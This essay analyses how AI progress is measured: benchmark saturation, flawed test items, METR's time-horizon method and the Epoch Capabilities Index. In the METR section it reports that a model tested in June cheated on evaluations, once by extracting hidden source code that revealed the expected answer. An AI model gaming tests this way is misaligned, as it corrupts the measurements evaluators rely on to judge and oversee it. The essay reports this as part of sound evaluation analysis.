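A fair comparison over time uses the Standard harness throughout, where the score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months. Comparing March's 0.5% with the 99.9% reached on the second harness in September would credit the model with gains that came from the software around it, though the second harness is arguably closer to how people actually use the model.

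Astra's results also show that a test distinguishes less well between levels of reasoning effort once it saturates. With the Standard harness, raising the model's reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, the scores at those settings were 98.4% and 98.6%, and the 99.9% came from a setting in between. The 24-point gap had shrunk to 0.2 points, and the ranking of the three settings may be noise. Other measures can still improve after the score nears its ceiling. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players, on average, and a later model could need fewer still.

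Top scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, rose from near zero to near the maximum in 14 months. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched with 50 problems in July 2025, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra, but on a corrected set of 43 problems that Epoch AI issued in June 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the change of problems can't explain most of the 93-point rise.

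A score of 98% on 43 problems means the model solved 42. Going from 41 to 42 correct answers raises the log-odds by 0.72, while going from 21 to 22 raises them by 0.09. Log-odds correct for the ceiling, but a single lucky answer near it can look like a big advance.

Humanity's Last Exam is a broad set of very hard questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Its series of scores ended in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 led on HLE-Diamond with 68%, which we can't compare with scores on the original exam. Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead a day later, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 was leading by mid-November, so the record is at least 68%.

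HLE-Diamond also has an easier half and a harder half. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge questions. If reasoning scores get close to their ceiling first, the overall score will rise more slowly even if models keep learning facts at the same pace.

### Faulty questions lower the ceiling

In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real software issues, and automated tests check each fix. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

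That comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The step from o3 (69.1%) to GPT-5 (74.9%) is a gain of 0.29 in log-odds if the ceiling is 100%, but 0.59, or twice as much, if it is 83.6%.

The true ceiling could be higher than 83.6%, because a flawed test may still accept some correct solutions, or lower, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems, which may have faults too. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that would reject a different but correct one, so a score well above 83.6% could partly reflect memorization. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and in September 2026 Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

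Epoch AI's revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. If the share was the same in Tier 4 and every error caused correct answers to be marked wrong, the highest possible score at launch would have been 58%, and the best model's 5% would have been about 9% of the sound problems. Even in this worst case, faulty questions explain little of the low starting score. They would have mattered much more later, when models would have appeared to stop improving at around 58%.

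Faulty questions also make up a growing share of models' errors as models improve, because the models solve more of the sound ones. This is probably why OpenAI found so many flaws among the problems that models kept failing. When a score levels off below 100%, it is worth checking the remaining questions for faults before drawing conclusions about the models.

### Do shrinking MMLU gains show diminishing returns?

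El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, uses MMLU scores to argue that AI research is producing diminishing returns. The yearly gain on the test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. He takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement should make the next one cheaper.

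Annual gains had to shrink, whatever the spending achieved, because scores can't exceed 100%. GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, and gaining 16.1 points a year for five more years would have brought the best score to 124.5%. We want to know whether ability grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2021. To estimate this roughly, we assume that the 2021 gain started from GPT-3's 44% and the 2025 gain ended at o3's 93%.

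| | 2021 (44% to 60.1%) | 2025 (89.4% to 93%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 16.1 | 3.6 |
| Gain in log-odds, ceiling at 100% | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Gain in log-odds, ceiling at 94% | 0.70 | 1.57 |

Progress slowed by about a third if the ceiling is 100%, but more than doubled if the ceiling is 94%, as Krakauer estimates. Allowing for lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test changes the size of both results but not their direction. The answer therefore depends on whether the last six points of MMLU are attainable, and neither figure is worth much as a measure of progress.

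To rule out a ceiling effect, El Louadi would need a test on which the best models stayed in the middle of the score range for the whole period, with the same questions, the same conditions and few faulty items. If yearly gains shrank there too, the ceiling couldn't be the reason. He would also need to match the spending to the models, because his totals come from investment trackers and cover AI research in general, most of which had nothing to do with raising MMLU scores.

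Scores rose faster over the same years on tests with more room for improvement. In Krakauer's data, the average gain was 34 points a year on MATH, compared with 9 on MMLU. GPT-5 also scored about twice as high as GPT-4.1 on AIME 2025. These results don't refute diminishing returns per dollar, which scaling laws predict. But MMLU is poor evidence for them, and the drop in its gains from 16.1 to 3.6 points is compatible with ability growing faster than before.

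### Does quick saturation show acceleration?

The speed at which models approach the maximum score on new benchmarks is also weak evidence that progress is accelerating, though people who hold that view often cite it. Benchmark makers choose tasks just beyond what current models can do, because a test that models already pass is useless and one on which every model will score zero for a decade is not much better. ARC Prize writes that its benchmarks must advance as frontier capabilities do.

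Suppose ability rises by a steady three log-odds units a year. Going from 5% to 95% takes 5.9 units, so a test of fairly uniform difficulty that starts at 5% will reach 95% in about two years. Similar tests introduced later, also starting at 5%, will take just as long. Steady progress would therefore produce a long run of benchmarks that each saturate within a few years. Evidence of acceleration would have to come from newer tests saturating faster than earlier ones that started at similar scores and had a similar spread of difficulty.

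The choice of questions affects a benchmark score. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, but Artificial Analysis uses only 40 in its index. It dropped the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models also solve the 30 easy ones, their scores on the full set would be 84% and 78%. In that case, dropping those questions lowered Astra's score by 12 points and nearly doubled its lead.

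When questions are picked for a test because models failed them, some of those failures are bad luck, and the same models would do a little better on a second try. The first few points of improvement on such a test may therefore not come from better models. Developers also optimise for well-known benchmarks, as Krakauer notes, which can raise one score faster than general ability.

A test maker can also give scores more room to rise by changing the scoring rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of simple tasks on which the top five models get 96% to 98% of single attempts right. When a model has to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a task, their average falls to 85.8%. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers on the test involve visual perception, so further gains will depend mostly on that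 skill.

Quick saturation shows that models were still improving. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% on the same harness, and luck can't plausibly explain most of that rise. But we can't tell from it whether models improved faster in 2026 than in 2024, because no earlier test had the same starting point and mix of tasks.

The way developers and evaluators retire benchmarks makes progress look faster. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests, although the first two were among the headline results for GPT-5 only last year. According to thezvi's list, the benchmark charts for GPT-6.2 in November 2026 omitted ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. Scores tend to drop out of view once they flatten, and scores on new tests start low, so a chart that shows successive benchmarks side by side will show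 one steep climb after another at almost any underlying pace. This is a large part of the reason for combining many tests into one index.

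## Why can task length grow exponentially while accuracy rises slowly?

METR's time horizon has no maximum, so it doesn't have to flatten as a test score does. In three years it rose about 200-fold, from 3.5 minutes of human work for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. An accuracy score that is already above a few percent can't rise by anything like that factor. Part of the contrast arises because errors accumulate over a long task, so a slightly lower chance of error at each step can multiply the length of task a model can complete.

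### From timed people to a time horizon

METR first times people on its tasks. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to finish each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.

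Each AI model then attempts the same tasks with a set of software tools, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or fail. METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks from 80 families of similar tasks, and says that models typically attempt each task eight times. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model cheated.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. It can be written as

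p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. If β is 0.6, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about a third. This is the logistic formula for test scores again, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split the work.

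### The series so far

METR (2026) published the values up to Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
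| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The last row postdates the correction, so the table slightly understates the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. This matters little given an interval whose upper bound is 13 times its lower bound.

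The growth rate depends a good deal on where the trend line starts. METR's January update gives doubling times for both its original suite of 170 tasks and the newer one of 228:

| Trend since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

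The first row still uses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because METR didn't rerun those models. The new tasks alone shortened the doubling time measured since 2023 by a fifth. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, steepening the trend line at both ends. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

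METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Since then, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The method needs both tasks that a model solves and tasks that it fails, and the best models fail too few.

Cheating has become a second obstacle. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which it cheated.

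In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that required judgment.

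### How small gains compound

Suppose a task consists of n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.5 and solving for n gives the length that the model completes half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

With 99% accuracy per step, n is about 69, and with 99.9% it is about 693. An extra 0.9 percentage points of accuracy therefore makes the tasks the model can complete ten times longer. When p is close to 1, n is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the task length.

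In the next table, the error rate halves from each row to the next.

| Accuracy per step | Gain in points | Steps at 50% success | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | | 34 | 13% |
| 99% | 1 | 69 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 138 | 61% |
| 99.75% | 0.25 | 277 | 78% |
| 99.875% | 0.125 | 554 | 88% |

The same improvement would look different on each measure. Progress would seem to be fading out on a test of single steps, and scores on a test of 100-step tasks would follow the upper part of an S-curve, while the achievable task length would keep doubling.

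The formula doesn't explain why error rates should keep falling by a constant factor. Any limit on accuracy below 100% would also limit task length. For example, if instructions that are ambiguous once in a thousand steps held accuracy at 99.9%, task length would stop growing at 693 steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, then tested how models behave over many steps. To separate carrying out a plan from devising one, they gave the model everything it needed. The model had a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. At each turn, it got one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

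The main experiments used open models of several sizes from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Most, including small ones, were almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. A one-turn test would have missed most of the benefit of size. Among reasoning models asked to do as many steps as possible in one turn, GPT-5 managed more than 1,000 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

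Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues put wrong answers into the record of earlier turns and measured accuracy at a later one. The more errors the record contained, the more mistakes the model made, beyond the effect of the record's length. This effect persisted in larger models without reasoning, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

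### Do steps really fail independently?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the same idea to METR's data in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He proposed that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. The chance of success would then fall exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon would be the half-life.

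On this reading, GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes corresponds to an 82% chance of completing each minute of human work. GPT-5's 214 minutes correspond to 99.7%, and Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 99.9%. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon more than tripled while the per-minute success rate rose by about 0.2 percentage points.

The model still applies when an AI system can recover from errors, as long as we count only the errors it fails to correct. If a system makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, one step in a thousand causes failure, and its horizon is about 693 steps instead of 69. Error recovery can therefore increase the horizon tenfold without any improvement in raw accuracy. This probably accounts for some of the actual growth, because *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the gains mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation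 to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

The finding by Sinha and colleagues suggests the opposite effect. If mistakes make further mistakes more likely, the risk per step rises during a task, and long tasks go worse than a constant error rate would predict. Repairs could also roughly offset these added mistakes, in which case a constant rate would fit even though the steps weren't independent.

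A stricter test of whether the failure rate is constant compares two points on the same model's curve. If it is constant, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of its 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite, which implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. For a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, a constant failure rate gives a 0.1% chance of success, while a logistic curve through Opus 4.5's two values gives about 21%.

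One likely reason for the flatter curve is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the risk of failure per minute were the same for every task, nearly all of them would have had mixed results. Ord's model might still fit each task, but only if the failure rate differs between tasks.

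METR's curve is not precise enough to settle the matter either. METR (2026) notes that the curve uses one slope for both easy and hard tasks, so doing better on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. This may partly explain Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

Horizons could also grow exponentially without errors compounding across steps. Longer tasks may be harder because they require rarer skills and knowledge, which have fewer examples in training data. If each doubling of task length requires the same additional ability, and ability rises steadily as developers add data and compute, the horizon will double at regular intervals. The logistic fit already makes this assumption about doublings by using the logarithm of task length, though whether that makes length a true scale of capability is a separate question. We can't identify the mechanism from the trend alone, but it matters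 for forecasts because errors per step and the supply of examples of long tasks could run into different limits.

### Few long tasks and few timed people

The most common complaint about METR's chart is that too few tasks support its upper end. In *How to Game the METR Plot*, Shashwat Goel, who co-wrote *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, pointed out that the suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the horizons of most 2025 frontier models fell. The tasks' subjects were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, even unintentionally.

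METR concedes much of this. Its January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which reduced the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But people had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, and METR estimated the lengths of the others. Lee reports that when Opus 4.6's estimate came out at twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

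The human times are uncertain even where METR has them. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR's description of the sample partly supports this, since most of the people it timed attended universities ranked in the world's top 100. They also had only as much context for each task as a new hire or freelancer would, so METR thinks its times are probably longer than a professional would need in a familiar job.

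In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors of this kind matter. METR averages only the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some people fail are harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

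We would expect this on a logarithmic scale, because multiplying every task length by the same number shifts the whole line without changing its slope. Only an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger people, and the public data can't rule this out.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

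METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. They involve no other agents and rarely include penalties for mistakes or limits on resources. Witkin notes that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the half of the tasks that METR rated messiest, and he thinks this should have been the headline result. Those models were much weaker than today's, so the 30% figure is out of date, but his point about the kind of task still applies.

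METR replies that it has never claimed otherwise. It reports that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

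The November tasks were a first test of work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. That is progress, but two verbal grades aren't enough to tell whether it is exponential.

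OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for the company's coding agents on its researchers' real work. The first two rows below show these rates for two ranges of task length. The last two rows are rough estimates from a logistic curve through those figures.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
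| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon is far below the 16 hours or more on METR's tasks, but it doubled in about five months, which is close to METR's pace. The odds of success rose 3.6-fold on the longer tasks and 2.9-fold on the shorter ones. This flattened the curve of success against task length, so the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% values are much less certain because they lie well outside the range of the data.

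*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, also finds slow growth at 80%. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. He calculates that projections based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times too high. Some of that gap may come from the projections themselves, which use ECI scores to predict horizons that METR hasn't measured. Naam also says METR's task times could be up to ten times too long because the workers it timed were new to their tasks, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

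### Is 50% too low a bar?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after the Mythos Preview result, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus mainly objects that a chart requiring only 50% success doesn't measure reliability, which he regards as the key problem with generative AI. He adds that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement if we demand 80% or 95% success.

Under the compounding formula, the length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the required success rate. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step can complete 693 steps half the time, but only 223 steps with 80% reliability and 10 steps with 99%. The formula still implies that these lengths all double together, so accepting a lower success rate allows longer tasks but doesn't change how fast task length grows.

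METR's reply relies on this sort of pattern. Its 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so it expects a similar trend at higher success rates. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be sensitive to any broken tasks. The reply is weaker than it looks because METR's fit doesn't estimate the 50% and 80% horizons independently.

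*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but difficulty varies, and the hard tasks shorten the true horizon more than the easy ones lengthen it. Correcting for this would delay forecasts by only about a year, because a tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings. METR has considered allowing tasks that take humans the same time to differ in difficulty. It called the effect unclear, but thought the change relatively unlikely to move its results outside their existing intervals.

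*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR underestimates the models because people also fail some long tasks. It replaces METR's fixed 50% success threshold with the success rate of METR's human testers, so a model's horizon is the longest task on which it is at least as reliable as they are. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. But when the model and human success curves have similar slopes, a slight improvement in the model moves their crossing point a long way, so the 1.9-month estimate is less robust.

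## Does the choice of scale decide the shape?

On a linear axis, METR's time horizon climbs so steeply that its first few years are barely visible, while the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen in a nearly straight line. Both charts cover many of the same models over the same years. Whether they disagree depends on what one step on each scale means, which isn't obvious for the ECI.

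### How the ECI puts different tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to compare models that have no useful test in common. Models released several years apart usually have none.

Their method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It then assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

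This is the logistic formula for a single test, with a slope added. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

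Suppose model A has taken only an easy test, model B has taken only a hard one, and each scored 73%. If both slopes are 1, each model is one unit above the difficulty of its own test. To compare them, we need to know how far apart the two difficulties are, and we can work this out from a third model that took both tests. It scored 88% on the easy test, which puts it two units above that test's difficulty, and 12% on the hard test, which puts it two units below. The hard test is therefore four units harder, and B is four units more capable than A.

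| | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 4) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | not taken (formula predicts 5%) | 1 |
| Linking model | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Model B | not taken (formula predicts 99%) | 73% | 5 |

The answer depends on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, B would be only 2.5 units above A with the same three models. Finding the slopes requires at least two models that took both tests. If their log-odds differ by 1 on the easy test and by 2 on the hard one, the hard test is twice as steep.

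A comparison between two real models can run through several other models and benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 2-70B scored 70% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, and GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath. GPT-4o mini took both GSM8K and a mock AIME, scoring 91% and 7%, and o4-mini took both the mock AIME and FrontierMath, scoring 82% and 17%. Through links like these, the index puts Llama 2-70B at 117 and GPT-5 at 150.

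Ho and colleagues estimated every capability, difficulty and slope together by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit didn't use release dates or training compute, so the formula doesn't build in a steady rise over time.

The zero and the unit of the capability scale are arbitrary. Predicted scores stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues put the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. On that scale, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which also gives a range of plausible values for each model, and sets its scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

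A single number can't capture everything about a model. Llama 2-13B and the tiny Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B scored almost the same on GSM8K (34% and 35%), but Epoch AI gives them 105 and 85 on the index because their scores on the other benchmarks differ.

### What "slowing" and "exponential" require

Scales differ in how much their numbers tell us:

| Scale | What the numbers carry | Example | Claims it can support |
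|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Places in a race | "This model is better than that one" |
| Interval | Order and the relative size of differences | Degrees Celsius | "Progress is steady", "Progress is slowing" |
| Ratio | Order, differences and a true zero | Length, duration | "Twice as capable", "Progress is exponential" |

A claim of exponential growth is about ratios, so it needs a scale with a true zero. Celsius is an interval scale: warming from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large a change as warming from 20 °C to 30 °C, but 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero is a convention. On an interval scale we can still claim that each year's gain is a constant multiple of the previous year's gain, because moving the zero doesn't change differences.

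The ECI is at best an interval scale, so percentage differences between scores are meaningless. GPT-5 scores 19% higher than GPT-4 on the index but 66% higher in the units of Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI's *FAQ* claims only that the scale is linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

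A benchmark score of 0% means no correct answers, but it does not mean zero ability. This distinction was central to a dispute about four benchmark charts. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, drew exponential curves through the scores and described AI as improving exponentially. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply on Substack, objected that the curve for GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, would pass 100% in five or six weeks. It concluded that the charts were evidence of logistic, slowing improvement.

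The reply is right to object to the curves, but its conclusion depends on the choice of scale, as Mollick's does. It counts GPT-5.4's 12-point gain on GDPval, from 71% to 83%, as a sign of slowing because earlier gains were larger. In odds, the same gain is a doubling, from about 2.4 to 4.9. Neither percentage points nor odds measure how much better the model became at professional work.

### One set of models, three shapes

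In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis (2026) makes the general case against reading shapes off these charts. He argues that no existing measure of general capability is even an interval scale, so each can show roughly which model is better but not by how much. He regards the ECI chart and the time-horizon chart as essentially the same picture on different axes.

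Ho and colleagues had already found the formula that connects them. In their units, a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly

e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-4's capability score of 1.60 corresponds to a time horizon of 3.8 minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 corresponds to about three hours. An increase of about one unit in capability is therefore a 48-fold increase in time horizon. According to Epoch AI, the relation at the index's launch was roughly one doubling of the horizon for every five ECI points.

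The next table applies that rule to five models and adds the ECI formula's predicted score for each on the original ARC-AGI. The last two columns are calculated from the first, not measured.

| Model | ECI | Implied horizon (GPT-4 = 1) | Predicted ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 1 | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 1.7 | 4% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | 10 | 36% |
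| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150 | 28 | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 166 | 256 | 99% |

From the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra, the average monthly gain rose by half on the ECI, rose about 19-fold on the implied horizon and fell by about a sixth on ARC-AGI. All three results come from the same five numbers, so whether progress sped up or slowed down, and by how much, depends on the scale.

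Some findings hold on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. If developers stopped producing better models, the best score would stop rising on every such scale. The date a model first passed a given level also stays the same, as does the number of months by which one developer trails another. But claims that progress is speeding up, slowing down or approaching a ceiling depend on the scale, because they are about the size of the gains.

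METR's data can also give two shapes. Lewis plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model completed, and the chart rose in nearly straight stretches. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about six percentage points. We would expect this if the tasks were spread evenly over about 17 doublings in length, say from one second to 30 hours, because each doubling would then bring about a seventeenth of the tasks within reach.

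### Was the latest upgrade bigger than all earlier progress?

Lewis compares two successive models to show why he doesn't accept minutes as units of capability. The horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to the horizon, that 426-minute gain was a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The same upgrade raised the share of METR's tasks completed by about eight percentage points.

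The example is fragile because the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is five hours, barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5. The general point doesn't depend on this example, since each doubling of an exponential adds as much as all the growth before it.

Lewis's objection also needs the premise that capability doesn't work like money, because that property applies to a savings account or a growing economy too, and we accept it there because every dollar counts the same. He argues that people don't talk about human ability in multiples. A mathematics student can finish in hours a problem that would take most of us weeks of study, but we wouldn't normally call the student a hundred times as capable.

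He also suggests that the exponential trend may come from how long people take on tasks rather than from AI. Psychologists find that the time people need for a task tends to rise exponentially with its difficulty, and that a more able person finishes in a constant fraction of the time a less able person needs. METR saw a large difference of this kind when its own software engineers completed tasks about ten times faster than the people it had hired to be timed on them. If human time rises exponentially with difficulty, an AI system that handles steadily harder tasks will show an exponentially growing time horizon.

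This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make the linear description the correct one. Lewis allows that time may be the right measure of capability, in which case steady gains in test scores would represent exponential gains in ability. An employer who pays by the hour has some reason to measure capability this way.

### How far the ECI's intervals are assumptions

The logistic formula determines what counts as an equal step on the ECI. It treats a rise from 85% to 95% on a benchmark as three times as large a capability gain as a rise from 50% to 60%. Ho and colleagues also tried a formula in which the score rises in a straight line with capability between 0% and 100%, which makes the two gains equal. Both formulas explained about the same share of the variation in scores (86.4% for the logistic, 86.8% for the straight line).

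Lewis slightly overstates the case in calling the two indistinguishable on the data, since the logistic version did better by about 18 points on the AIC, the criterion Krakauer used to compare curves. Data can sometimes decide such a question. Chess federations moved their Elo ratings from a normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players were winning more often than the normal curve predicted. But AI benchmarks give much noisier results near 0% and 100%, where the candidate formulas differ most.

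Lewis thinks the choice between such formulas matters little for the overall picture. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Suppose progress in models is slowing while designers write new tests that each cover a narrower range of difficulty. Scores on the new tests could still rise as fast as before. The ECI formula can distinguish this slowdown from steady progress by giving the new tests steeper slopes, but only if all the benchmark curves have the same shape. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

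Real benchmarks break the assumption. Scores on a test made of very easy and very hard questions stall in the middle of the range, a pattern no single logistic curve can fit. With dozens of benchmarks, some of these errors should cancel. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped benchmarks at random, the typical trend barely changed, so it doesn't depend on a few unusual tests. However, random removal can't expose a bias that most benchmarks share, and Lewis suspects that such a bias caused the ECI's bend in 2024.

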